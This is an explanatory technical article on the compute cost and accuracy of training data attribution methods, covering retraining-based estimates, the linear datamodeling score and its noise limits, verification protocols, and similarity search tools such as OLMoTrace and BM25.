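# Computational cost and accuracy in training data attribution

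## What attribution estimates and what an exact answer costs

Training data attribution estimates how much each of a machine-learning model's training examples contributed to a particular behaviour, often a mistake. The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* describes a language model that gave wrong information about its own knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains no text. A search tool called OLMoTrace found examples that probably caused the error in the fine-tuning data, the smaller set that developers use to train a model further after its main training. But a developer who wants to repair the model needs to know whether retraining it without those examples would eliminate the wrong answer.

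A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and a large language model has billions of them. The loss measures how badly the model's prediction fits an example, and training lowers it through repeated small changes to the parameters. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to every parameter, and it sets the direction of each change. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point in training. The query is the behaviour under investigation, expressed as a single number, such as the loss on one test example or the log-probability of the false cutoff date.

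### A weight for every example

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, a work on differentiating through training, use a notation that suits nearly every method. Give each of the *n* training examples a weight *wᵢ*, which multiplies that example's loss during training. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1. A weight of 0 removes the example, and a weight of 0.5 halves its pull. Write A(*w*) for the parameters that training produces from the weights *w*, with the architecture, learning rate and everything else about the run held fixed, and φ for the function that reads the query off the trained model. Then

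f(*w*) = φ(A(*w*)).

The leave-one-out effect of example *i* is f with *wᵢ* = 0 and every other weight at 1, minus f with all weights at 1. If the query is a loss, a positive effect means the example helped, because the loss is higher without it.

Linear regression is simple enough to do this by hand. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) shows how one outlier at *x* = 5, *y* = 1.2 pulls a fitted line away from data that follow *y* = 2*x*. With just three points from that line, at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, plus the outlier, the least-squares line through the origin has slope 34/39, or about 0.87. The query, the squared error at a test point *x* = 4, *y* = 8, is then 20.4. It falls to 11.0 when the outlier's weight is 0.5, and to 0 when the weight is 0, because the slope is then exactly 2. The outlier's leave-one-out effect is therefore −20.4. Each new setting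 of the weights takes only a line of arithmetic here because f has a formula, but a neural network has no such formula, so each new setting requires a training run.

Neural network training is also partly random. Two runs on identical data start from different initial parameters and process the examples in a different order, so they can produce different outputs on individual test examples. This makes f(*w*) a random quantity. Most of the older retraining work estimates its average over many runs, which describes the training procedure. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the initial parameters and the data order, and ask how a specific model would have turned out with different training data. The developer with the wrong cutoff date probably cares about the specific model.

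"Contributed" could also be defined without reference to retraining. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) traces outputs through components inside one trained model, and argues that the retraining counterfactual is an important target but not the only ground truth for why that model behaves as it does. That seems right, and for some purposes explaining the model's internals may be more useful. But deciding whether to delete data requires predicting what retraining without it would do.

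### Supporting text and causal data

Training text can contain an answer without having caused the model to give it, though the two are easily confused. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a source corroborative if it supports what an output claims, and contributive if it is training data that influenced the model to produce that output. An encyclopedia article written after training ended can corroborate an answer but cannot have contributed to it.

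Conversely, attribution methods sometimes flag training texts that have no visible connection with the query. Worledge and colleagues regard this as a practical defect, because someone tracing the origin of a piece of misinformation wants to know which of the flagged texts contain it. Their concern is reasonable, but a text that looks unrelated may still have affected the output. Finding out whether it did requires knowing what the model would have produced without that text in its training data.

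OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a response from one of the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models and finds long, unusual passages in it that occur word for word in the model's training data. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 4.5 seconds per response. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to read the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence supporting it. The Decoder's account goes further by saying that the wrong cutoff "came from" the fine-tuning examples. Those examples are plausible causes, but the same wrong date might appear in hundreds of other documents, in which case deleting the retrieved ones would change nothing.

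Benchmarks can also blur the distinction. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced a gradient-based method, describes fact tracing as the task of finding the training examples that cause a language model to state a fact. But the benchmark it uses scores a method on whether it retrieves abstracts that *express* the same fact. A good score shows that the method finds supporting text, but not whether removing that text would make the model forget the fact.

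### Training again without the data

Measuring leave-one-out effects exactly means retraining the model without each example in turn, so *n* examples require *n* new runs on top of the original. Liu and colleagues report that the post-training data of OLMo 2 32B, the largest model OLMoTrace covers, holds 1.7 million documents. An exact answer to a question like the one about the cutoff date would therefore mean repeating post-training 1.7 million times. Doing the same for pre-training, with some three billion documents, is infeasible.

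Even that count assumes a fixed random seed. If the target is the average over seeds, one run per example is too noisy. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, studied the probability that a freshly trained image classifier labels a given test image correctly. Estimating one training example's effect on that probability with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs, so estimating the effects of all *n* examples takes on the order of *n*/σ². With 50,000 examples and σ = 0.1, that is five million runs for estimates with a standard deviation of ten percentage points of accuracy, which is coarse for measuring the effect of a single image.

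Feldman and Zhang kept the number of runs from growing with the number of training examples, *n*, by leaving out many examples at once. They trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so every run gave information about all the examples, whether included or excluded. The estimated influence of example *i* on a test image is the share of models trained with *i* that classify the image correctly, minus the same share for models trained without *i*. This estimate is called empirical influence. Feldman and Zhang used 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 each for the smaller image sets MNIST and CIFAR-100. Their error bound for 4,000 models gives a root-mean-square error of at most about 0.035, and they counted influences of at least 0.15 as significant.

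Training on random subsets saves compute, but it estimates the average effect of adding an example to a random subset of the data, which may differ from its effect on a model trained on all the data. Larger subsets narrow the gap, but fewer models then exclude any given example, so the estimates are noisier. Feldman and Zhang also tried a version that took much less compute, in which they trained the network once and refitted only its last layer on each subset. It failed completely at detecting memorised examples, and its influence estimates were much worse.

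Datamodels fit a regression to the same kind of data. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained models on random subsets of the training set and recorded each model's output on a target image. They then fitted a linear function that predicts this output from which examples the subset contains, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. Each example's coefficient is its attribution score. On subsets not used to fit the regression, the predictions correlated above 0.99 with the average output of models trained on those subsets. The linear datamodeling score, now a common accuracy test for methods that need less computation, takes its name from this work. With half-size subsets and enough models, an ordinary least-squares fit to whether each model classifies the target correctly gives Feldman and Zhang's estimates up to a constant factor.

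The best subset size depends on how many training images a prediction relies on. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If every run includes nearly all the training data, there are always enough other planes on blue skies for the model to get the picture right, so no single image seems to matter, although together they matter a great deal. Small subsets sometimes leave out the whole group and so reveal its effect. Large subsets work better for an unusual picture that depends on two or three training images. Leave-one-out is the extreme case of a large subset, and it can return zeros for examples that are jointly indispensable.

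To cover several subset sizes, the study trained 3.15 million models on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, and another 825,000 on satellite photographs. This was feasible because training a CIFAR-10 model on half the data took 17 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. A machine with eight of these processors could train 40,000 such models a day, so the 300,000 models trained on half the data would take seven and a half days. If each run took a day, the same runs would take more than 800 years one after another.

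Data Shapley defines the value of example *i* as the average improvement in performance when *i* is added to a random subset of the other examples. The subset's size is chosen at random first, so the average covers all sizes. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) proposed the method in *What is your data worth?* as a fair basis for paying people for their data. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Suppose two examples are exact duplicates and either one alone raises accuracy by ten points. Leave-one-out gives both of them zero, since the other copy is always there, while the Shapley value gives each five points.

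Ghorbani and Zou justify the choice by three conditions: an example that never changes performance gets zero, interchangeable examples get equal values, and values add up across separate performance scores. Their claim that leave-one-out fails these conditions appears to be a mistake, since Hammoudeh and Lowd list it among the valuations that satisfy all three, and this is easy to check. The two methods actually differ in how they treat duplicates, because Shapley values sum to the total gain from the data, while leave-one-out effects generally do not.

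Computing exact Shapley values requires training a model on every subset of the *n* training examples, or 2ⁿ models. The usual approximation draws a random ordering of the data, adds the examples one by one, retrains after each addition and credits each example with the resulting change in performance. Ghorbani and Zou stop partway through an ordering once further additions barely change performance. Without that shortcut, and if the values take about *n* orderings to stabilize, the method needs roughly *n*² training runs, or a million for a data set of 1,000 patients.

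For a training set of 50,000 examples, then, the bills look roughly like this:

| Method | Training runs | With 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, fixed seed | *n* + 1 | 50,001 |
| Leave-one-out, averaged over seeds | about *n*/σ² | 5 million at σ = 0.1 |
| Empirical influence | set by the precision wanted | 4,000 (CIFAR-100) |
| Datamodels | set by the precision wanted | 300,000 (CIFAR-10, half-size subsets) |
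| Data Shapley, random orderings | about *n*² | 2.5 billion, before cutting orderings short |

### Four kinds of cost

Training runs are only part of what a method requires. Hammoudeh and Lowd distinguish the time for the first query, the time each further query adds, and storage. In leave-one-out, for example, all *n* + 1 models can be reused for a second query by running the new test example through each of them. This takes no more training, but it requires storing *n* + 1 full sets of parameters. Discarding the models avoids this storage but means repeating all the training for the second query. Datamodels also reuse trained models across queries. One pool served all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and each image needed only its own regression.

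The right balance between preparation and computation per query depends on how many queries there will be. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) describes an organisation that pays royalties to data contributors each time its model answers. Such an organisation can do a lot of computation in advance but needs each query to take very little. A developer who wants to explain a single wrong answer may accept a lot of computation for that one query. Methods built for one of these situations can be poorly suited to the other. For example, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that MAGIC becomes computationally demanding for studying many test examples individually.

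The fourth requirement is access to the training data and records, which money cannot always buy. Retraining requires the complete data and the training recipe. Some estimates require only the data and the final parameters. Others require checkpoints from the middle of training, or a log of which examples went into each batch and in what order. If nobody saved these, developers have to repeat the run, which may not reproduce the same model. What they save during training therefore limits which attribution methods they can use later.

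Less compute-intensive methods replace f with an approximation that needs few or no new training runs. Most give each example one score and predict the effect of removing a group by adding its members' scores. As *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out, this lets the same scores for a query work for groups of any size, but it ignores interactions between examples. For example, the duplicates above each score zero but have a joint effect of ten points.

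The methods fall into three broad families. Similarity search ranks training examples by how closely their text, or the model's internal representation of them, resembles the query. Gradient-based methods use the finished model or a few checkpoints to estimate how each example changed the parameters and whether that change affected the model's behavior on the query. Influence functions are one such method, and they also account for the curvature of the loss. Differentiation through training goes back through the steps of the training run to compute how the model's behavior on the query responds to a small change in each weight *wᵢ*.

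## How accuracy is measured

Attribution scores can be used to predict how a model would behave if it were trained on any subset of the training data, so a tester can check them by retraining on some subsets and comparing the predictions with the results. *TRAK* introduced a metric based on this test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

### The linear datamodeling score

Write f(S) for the query's value after training on a subset S. This is f(*w*) with a weight of 1 for the examples in S and 0 for the rest. For one query, the LDS takes four steps:

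1. Draw *m* random subsets of the training set, all the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset S and record f(S).
3. Predict each result by summing the attribution scores of the examples in S. Call this sum g(S).
4. Rank the subsets by f and by g, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

The scores have to describe the effect of including an example, so leave-one-out effects need their signs flipped first. Some studies remove a small share of the training data and sum the scores of the removed examples instead of the retained ones. Reversing the sign of this sum gives the same ranking, because the scores of the whole training set have a fixed total. Identical rankings give an LDS of 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The LDS for a test set is the average over its queries.

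Here is a case with five subsets, where the query is a loss:

| Subset | Predicted change | True change | Predicted rank | True rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.03 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.06 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.04 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 4. When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6*S*/(*m*(*m*² − 1)), where *S* is this sum. That gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

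Multiplying every prediction by ten would leave the ranks unchanged, so the LDS would still be 0.8, but the predicted change for subset E would become 0.5 when the true change is 0.04. In practice, Ilyas and Engstrom found that the predictions of TRAK and of EK-FAC, an approximation used in influence functions, were not of the right order of magnitude, and had to rescale them to fit on the same plot as the true losses. A developer who needs to know whether a deletion would change the loss enough to matter should therefore compare the predicted and true values as well as their ranks.

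Five subsets are also far too few. Of the 120 possible orderings of five items, eight score 0.8 or more, so a random ranking would do this well about 7% of the time. A useless method's score on one query varies around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 for 100 subsets and about 0.06 for 300. Averaging over many queries reduces this noise less than it might seem to because, as *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out, every query uses the same retrained models, so the errors are correlated across queries.

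Summing scores also leaves out interactions. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data. The query equals 1 if the subset contains at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. Training on groups 1 and 2, or on groups 3 and 4, therefore gives 0, while training on groups 1 and 3, or on groups 2 and 4, gives 1. No additive scores can reproduce these results, because the predictions for the first two subsets and the predictions for the last two must both add up to the sum of all four scores, but the true values add up to 0 and 2. A method gets no credit for modeling the interaction correctly if the tester keeps only one score per group.

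### Noise from the random seed

Even perfect scores cannot predict how f(S) varies with the random seed. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction f̂(*w*) into two parts:

E[(f̂(*w*) − f(*w*))²] = (f̂(*w*) − E[f(*w*)])² + E[(f(*w*) − E[f(*w*)])²]

The expectation E is an average over random seeds. The first term on the right is the reducible error, the squared distance between the prediction and the average result. The second is the irreducible error, the variance between seeds, which no choice of scores can lower. Suppose the loss after training on some subset averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the prediction is 2.1. The expected squared error is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, and even the best prediction, 2.0, would have an expected squared error of 0.09.

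This noise also limits the correlation. Suppose each subset's result is averaged over *k* seeds, and let *s* be the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. A method that perfectly predicts each subset's average over all possible seeds then has a Pearson correlation of 1/√(1 + *s*/*k*) with the measured results. If the two variances are equal, this is about 0.71 with one seed per subset and about 0.89 with four. The LDS uses ranks, for which the limits are about 0.69 and 0.89 if the values are normally distributed. *TRAK* averaged five models for each of its 100 subsets, which raises the limit but takes five times as many training runs as one model per subset.

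Attribution scores can also be noisy, because most methods compute them from a model that has its own random seed. In an *f-INE* (2025) experiment, a training example received a high influence score when it came early in the data order and a much lower one when it came later. If the scores add as much noise to the predictions as the seed adds to the measured results, the limit of 0.71 falls to 0.5. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* notes that researchers commonly average a method's scores over several runs because of this noise. A published LDS may therefore be based on scores averaged over many models, and a single run of the same method would probably have a lower LDS.

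Averaging over seeds can hide real effects of the data. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, predict how the whole distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the dataset. They identify training examples that drastically change this distribution without necessarily changing its mean. For instance, an example might improve half of all runs and worsen the other half by the same amount, so its average effect would be zero.

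### One model or the average model

Ilyas and Engstrom's single-model setting fixes the seed and data order, which leaves no irreducible error, so a perfect method could reach an LDS of 1. To retrain without some examples, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* sets their weights to zero and holds all randomness fixed. Deleting the examples outright could also change the training run by moving the remaining ones into different batches.

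A perfect single-model method would also solve the average-model problem, because one could apply it to many seeds and average the predictions. But a method that predicts the average perfectly can still wrongly predict how a particular model would have responded to the change in data.

LDS values from the two settings are therefore not comparable. A score of 0.6 is close to the maximum in an average-model test whose limit is 0.69, but well below the maximum in a single-model test. A method designed to predict the average response can also score lower in a single-model test. If a model's response to removing data is the average response plus a seed-specific part of equal variance, a perfect predictor of the average again reaches a Pearson correlation of only 0.71.

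Removing a larger share of the data can also raise or lower the score. It can lower the score because most methods assume that the effects of removing individual examples add up, which tends to be less accurate for larger removals. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, exact influence scores for an image classifier had an LDS of 0.91 when 1% of the data was removed and 0.78 when 5% was removed, although both figures were above 0.99 for a small language model.

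Removing less data produces smaller effects, which seed noise can drown out. If effects add up, the variance due to the choice of subset is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share removed, so it is about 25 times larger at 50% than at 1%. If seed noise limits the Pearson correlation to 0.71 for half-size subsets with one seed each, the same noise limits it to about 0.20 when 1% is removed. Removing less data can raise the score in a single-model test and lower it in an average-model test. A comparison between methods is fair only if they share the removal fraction, the treatment of seeds and preferably the retrained models.

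### Other tests

**Removing single examples.** This test correlates the predicted effect of leaving out each training example with the measured effect. In *dattri*, a software library for data attribution, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the test with the LDS and mislabelled-data detection. Using 5,000 images of handwritten digits, they trained 5,000 leave-one-out models for logistic regression and 5,000 for a small neural network. On the leave-one-out test, every method did better than chance for logistic regression, but none worked well for the network, even though some still had a clearly positive LDS.

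Seed noise is one possible reason for a leave-one-out correlation near zero. If effects add up, removing a random half of 5,000 examples gives about 1,250 times as much variance as removing one example. Noise that barely affects the LDS can therefore obscure a leave-one-out effect, and the low correlation may reflect the measurements more than the attribution scores. The leave-one-out test also misses examples that matter only jointly, such as duplicates.

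**Removing the top-ranked examples** and retraining the model is the test closest to what a developer who wants to delete data would do. *TRAK* applied it to CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, the paper removed the highest-scoring training examples, retrained ten times and measured how much the similarity between the image and its caption fell. Removing the 400 examples TRAK scored highest, less than 0.5% of the data, lowered the similarity by 0.36, compared with 0.11 for removing the 400 nearest neighbours in CLIP's own representation.

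The LDS can easily miss this kind of effect because its subsets are random. If 20 documents contain the same false cutoff date, removing a random 1% of the data has about a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of removing all of them, and removing a random half would do so about once in a million draws. But removing the top-ranked examples checks only one end of the ranking, and the drop may be small if other examples can take their place. It also takes a lot of compute because each query needs its own retraining. The CLIP test implies 1,000 training runs for each combination of method and number of examples removed.

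**Finding mislabelled data.** The tester gives some training examples wrong labels, then ranks all the examples by self-influence, which is an example's attribution score when the query is that same example. Accuracy is measured as the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one, so 0.5 is chance. This test doesn't require retraining the model with examples removed.

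Self-influence does not directly measure how one example affects another. A simple gradient method takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the query's, so an example's self-influence score is the squared length of its gradient. Mislabelled examples often have large gradients because the model fits them badly, so the method can find them even if it predicts no other effect correctly. A useful method can also fail to find mislabelled examples. Deng and colleagues show that cosine similarity between gradients cannot beat chance at this, since every gradient has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself, but the same method did better than chance on the LDS in their experiments.

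A tester can train the finished model for a few more steps on the examples an attribution method retrieved, and check whether the model's output on the query changes more than it does after training on random examples. This takes very little compute, even for a large model. However, it measures the effect of seeing an example again at the end of training, which may differ from the effect of never having seen it. If the model has already learned an example thoroughly, more training on it may do almost nothing, even though leaving it out from the start would have mattered.

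The test also favours some methods over others. After one small step of plain gradient descent, the change in the query is approximately proportional to the dot product of the two gradients. A method that ranks examples by this dot product at the final checkpoint is therefore almost guaranteed to do well, whether or not it predicts the results of retraining.

### What the test itself costs

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* used 300 retrained models for each of two removal fractions, or 600 per seed. Its image results are averages over ten seeds, which implies about 6,000 runs, because a single-model test needs separate retrained models for each seed. *TRAK* needed 500 for each average-model test. The same retrained models can serve every query and every method, so the computation per comparison falls quickly in a large benchmark. Deng and colleagues publish their retrained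 models for this purpose, including 50 per setting for computing the LDS.

A developer whose model differs from the published ones has to train new models for the test. If one training run takes a day on one machine, 300 runs take 300 machine-days, which is probably much longer than computing the scores takes. Using a smaller model or a short fine-tuning run makes the test practical, but the developer then has to assume that the method's accuracy carries over to the full-sized model.

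### Checking scores from someone else

Checking accuracy is harder for people who rely on attribution scores they did not compute. For example, a company might pay data contributors in proportion to their scores, and the contributors would lack the compute to recompute them all. In *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025) propose a way for someone with limited compute to verify the scores.

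A checker can measure the mean squared error of the company's predictions by retraining on random subsets of the training data. Measuring it to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² runs, regardless of the number of training examples. But this does not show whether better scores exist. The company could compute accurate scores and then halve them all, which would also halve its payments. A checker who measured an error of 0.22 would not know that the unhalved scores could have reduced it to 0.022. The LDS would not reveal the halving either, because halving every score leaves the ranks unchanged.

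The checker therefore needs to know the lowest error that any additive scores could achieve. Karchmer and colleagues use an earlier algorithm by Saunshi and colleagues that estimates this without finding the best scores. It trains models on pairs of related subsets and averages the product of their outputs. Let ρ be the correlation between the two subsets, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. The average product is then

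B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …

where B₀ comes from the mean output, B₁ from the separate effects of individual examples, and each later term from interactions between that number of examples. Measurements at small values of ρ give estimates of B₀ and B₁. Subtracting these from the total at ρ = 1 leaves the part that additive scores cannot explain. The algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε³ runs, so the protocol passes most of this work to the company:

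1. The checker sends the company a list of about 1/ε³ subsets, with a random seed for each, and secretly selects about 1/ε² of them to repeat.
2. The company trains a model on every subset in the list and returns the models along with its attribution scores.
3. The checker repeats the selected runs and rejects the scores if any model does not match. If they all match, the checker uses the company's models to estimate the lowest possible error.
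4. The checker trains about 1/ε² further models to measure the error of the submitted scores, and accepts them if this is close enough to the lowest possible error.

A company that falsifies many models will probably get caught. If it falsifies 30 out of 1,000 and the checker repeats 100, the chance of escaping is about 4%. A company that falsifies only a few is less likely to be caught, but this barely changes the estimate because the protocol assumes that the query's value stays within fixed bounds. Karchmer and colleagues prove that, even if the company has unlimited compute, the checker has at most a small, chosen probability of accepting scores whose error is more than ε above the lowest possible.

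The number of training runs the checker needs does not grow with the size of the dataset, though each run usually takes longer on a larger one. Greater precision requires many more runs because the number scales with 1/ε², which is 100 for ε = 0.1 and 10,000 for ε = 0.01, before multiplying by constants and a term for the desired confidence. The checker also needs enough compute to train the model repeatedly, as well as the full training set and recipe, which a company may not want to share.

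Training must also be reproducible from a seed. Parallel computation on graphics processors can produce slightly different models from the same seed, so the checker may have to compare outputs or final losses within some tolerance. An honest company can also fail the check if it used an approximation such as influence functions, because its scores may be too far from the best additive scores to pass at a small ε.

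The guarantee covers the total prediction error, so it gives individual contributors only weak protection. The protocol codes inclusion as +1 and exclusion as −1. If each example has a 50% chance of inclusion, the gap between the submitted scores' error and the lowest possible error equals the sum of the squared errors in the individual scores. With 50,000 examples and a query value between −1 and 1, the root-mean-square size of the best scores is at most about 0.0045. A company could add 0.01, more than twice that size, to the scores of 100 favoured contributors and widen the gap by only 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. Detecting this reliably would require an ε below 0.01, and therefore more than 10,000 retraining runs even before including constant factors.

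## Searching for similar training examples

Similarity search takes the least compute of the three families because it doesn't take the training run into account. It starts from the text of the prompt and response rather than a value such as the loss. Most of the compute goes into building an index of the training data, after which each lookup is fast.

### Matching exact text

OLMoTrace finds word-for-word matches with a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. In "to be or not to be", the six starting positions sort into the order 6, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1, which puts the two occurrences of "to be" (positions 5 and 1) side by side. Because all occurrences of a phrase are adjacent in the list, a program can find them by repeatedly halving the part left to search, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion tokens. Each position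 takes 43 bits to store, so a single array of 4.6 trillion positions would fill about 25 terabytes.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out the search in four steps:

1. Split the response into tokens.
2. From each token that starts a word, find the longest stretch of the response that also occurs in the training data.
3. Adjust the ends of each match so that it doesn't break a word or include a delimiter.
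4. Discard any match that lies inside a longer one.

In OLMoTrace's example, a short biography of Celine Dion, the matches include "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988". Each fragment may come from a different document or from many documents. OLMoTrace then uses BM25, a word-overlap score, to rank the documents it finds.

Exact matching becomes less accurate when text has been slightly edited. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. The paper reports mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of scores that are 1 when the correct source ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, and so on. OLMoTrace had a higher MRR than another matching method, HST, on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its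 MRR was about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than HST's, because each new name split the match into shorter pieces that many documents share.

A model can also reproduce a text that its training data does not contain in full. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Weren't Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues) shows that models can still complete texts word for word after those texts were deleted from the training data. Presumably the remaining data held near-copies or fragments that were enough to reconstruct them. An exact search of that data for the full text would return no matches.

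### Shared words and embeddings

BM25 needs only shared words, in any order. For a query *q* and a training document *d*, it adds up a score for each query word *t*:

BM25(*q*, *d*) = Σₜ idf(*t*) · *c* / (*c* + *k*(1 − *b* + *b*·*L*/*L̄*))

Here *c* is the number of times *t* occurs in the document, *L* is the document's length and *L̄* is the average document length. The constants *k* and *b* are often about 1.2 and 0.75. The weight idf(*t*) is ln(1 + (*N* − *nₜ* + 0.5)/(*nₜ* + 0.5)), where *N* is the number of documents and *nₜ* is the number that contain *t*. In a collection of 19.6 million sentences, a word in 100 of them has a weight of about 12.2, while a word in half of them has a weight of 0.7. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word count about twice as much as one, so repetition affects the score much less than rarity does.

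The index lists, for each word, the documents that contain it. A lookup reads only the lists for the words in the query, so it skips most of the collection. But it doesn't match "physicians" in a document to "doctors" in a query.

Embeddings can find training examples that are similar in meaning to a query. A neural network called an encoder converts each text into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers, and learns to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The search converts the query in the same way and returns the training examples with the nearest embeddings, usually measured by dot product or cosine similarity. At 384 numbers of two bytes each, the embeddings of 365 million web passages take up about 280 gigabytes. Comparing the query with all of them is feasible, but approximate indexes save time by searching only the most promising groups of embeddings, at the risk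 of missing a few near neighbours.

The model being studied can also serve as the encoder, since its internal activations are already lists of numbers. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* uses activations to build one vector for a change in the model's behaviour and one for each training example, then matches them by cosine similarity. It checks the matches by editing the dataset and retraining.

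None of these searches needs a gradient. Embedding a text takes one forward pass through the encoder, and BM25 doesn't use a neural network. Computing a gradient takes both a forward and a backward pass through the model, and the gradient for a model with eight billion parameters contains eight billion numbers.

BM25 and separate encoders save computation, but they don't use the model being studied, so they can't distinguish between models trained on the same data. Suppose a developer trains two models on the same data with different random seeds, and only one gives the wrong cutoff date. Searching for training documents that explain the wrong date would return the same results for both models.

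### Information that similarity omits

A linear model shows what else is missing. Let the model predict *w*·*x* for an input *x*, and let *r* be its error on a training example, the correct value minus the prediction. One step of gradient descent on the squared error of example *i*, with learning rate η, changes the prediction for a query input *x_q* by

η · *rᵢ* · (*xᵢ* · *x_q*).

A nearest-neighbour search computes only the last factor, the similarity between the two inputs. It leaves out the error *rᵢ*, which determines the direction of the change. With η = 0.1 and a similarity of 0.9, an error of +1 raises the query's prediction by 0.09 and an error of −1 lowers it by the same amount. Two training documents with questions about the cutoff date, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer, can be equally similar to the query but change its prediction in opposite directions.

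The effect of a training step also depends on the size of the error. If the model's error on the example is only 0.01, the step changes the prediction by just 0.0009, however similar the example is. A static index doesn't record how large the error was when the model trained on the example.

The formula also covers only one step, so it doesn't account for what the model would have learned from other examples. If 20 documents state the same wrong date, all 20 will rank near the top, even if removing any one of them would have no effect.

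### Finding a fact and changing a prediction

Fact tracing, a benchmark that Akyürek and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the usual way to compare similarity search with gradient methods. As *TRAK* describes it, the tester fine-tunes a language model on a set of abstracts and keeps only the facts that the model gets right after fine-tuning but not before. The fine-tuning data as a whole must therefore have supplied what the model was missing. The tester then assumes that the abstracts responsible are the ones that state the fact.

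Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested that assumption on an eight-billion-parameter model they trained from scratch on 160 billion tokens of web text. They compared BM25, the embedding model Gecko, TRAK, and their own gradient-based method, TrackStar. For each of 5,415 facts, such as the country Carleton College is in, each method retrieved ten sentences from 19.6 million in Wikipedia abstracts. On average, only 2.5 of the 19.6 million sentences state a given fact.

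Chang and colleagues scored the retrieved sentences in two ways. They measured whether the sentences state the fact, using MRR and how often such a sentence appears in the top ten. They also measured whether the sentences affect the model, using what they call the tail-patch score. For each of the top ten sentences, they took one training step on that sentence alone, starting from the final checkpoint, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The score is the average change over these sentences and all the facts.

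BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state the fact, but worse at finding sentences that raise the probability of the answer. Many of TrackStar's top-ranked examples did not state the fact. Some reinforced the model's priors about common names or about the type of answer a question requires. A sentence about another American college, for instance, might make "USA" a more likely answer for Carleton. The two rankings became more alike as Chang and colleagues increased the model's size and the amount of training data.

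BM25's lead at finding facts is a more reliable result than TrackStar's lead on the tail-patch score. That score is a form of the extra-training test, which favours gradient methods. It suits TrackStar especially well because TrackStar rescales its gradients with statistics from the optimizer, the algorithm that uses gradients to update parameters during training. TrackStar's advantage may therefore not hold when the sentences are removed before training.

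Gradient-based methods can still do badly on both measures. The earlier benchmark had only about 300 wrong candidates per fact, and TRAK reached an MRR of 0.401 when Chang and colleagues replicated that setting. With all 19.6 million sentences as candidates, its MRR fell to 0.001, and training on the sentences it chose lowered the probability of the correct answer on average. Chang and colleagues put this down largely to the function whose gradient TRAK uses and to the fact that TRAK doesn't scale all gradients to the same length. A retrieval score from a small candidate set is therefore a poor guide to how well a method searches a full training corpus.

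### When no single source matters

Even a perfect search cannot find the training example responsible for an output if no single example is responsible. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, studied this problem in diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. For each generated image, they removed one source at a time from the training data (a single image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist) and generated the image again from the same noise. They call the largest change from any one removal the counterfactual radius. If it is small, no single source made much difference to the image.

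Retraining for every removal would have taken far too long, so Dai and Gifford built models that allow a source to be removed without retraining. Each model is an ensemble that averages the predictions of separately trained diffusion models, called components. Each source gets its own binary code, and all codes contain the same number of 1s. A component trains on a source only if the source's code has a 1 in that component's position. To remove a source, they drop every component that trained on it. At least one remaining component trained on each other source, because two different codes with the same number of 1s must each have a 1 where the other has a 0. With 20 components and ten 1s per code, there are 184,756 codes, so 20 components would be enough to remove any one of 162,770 images.

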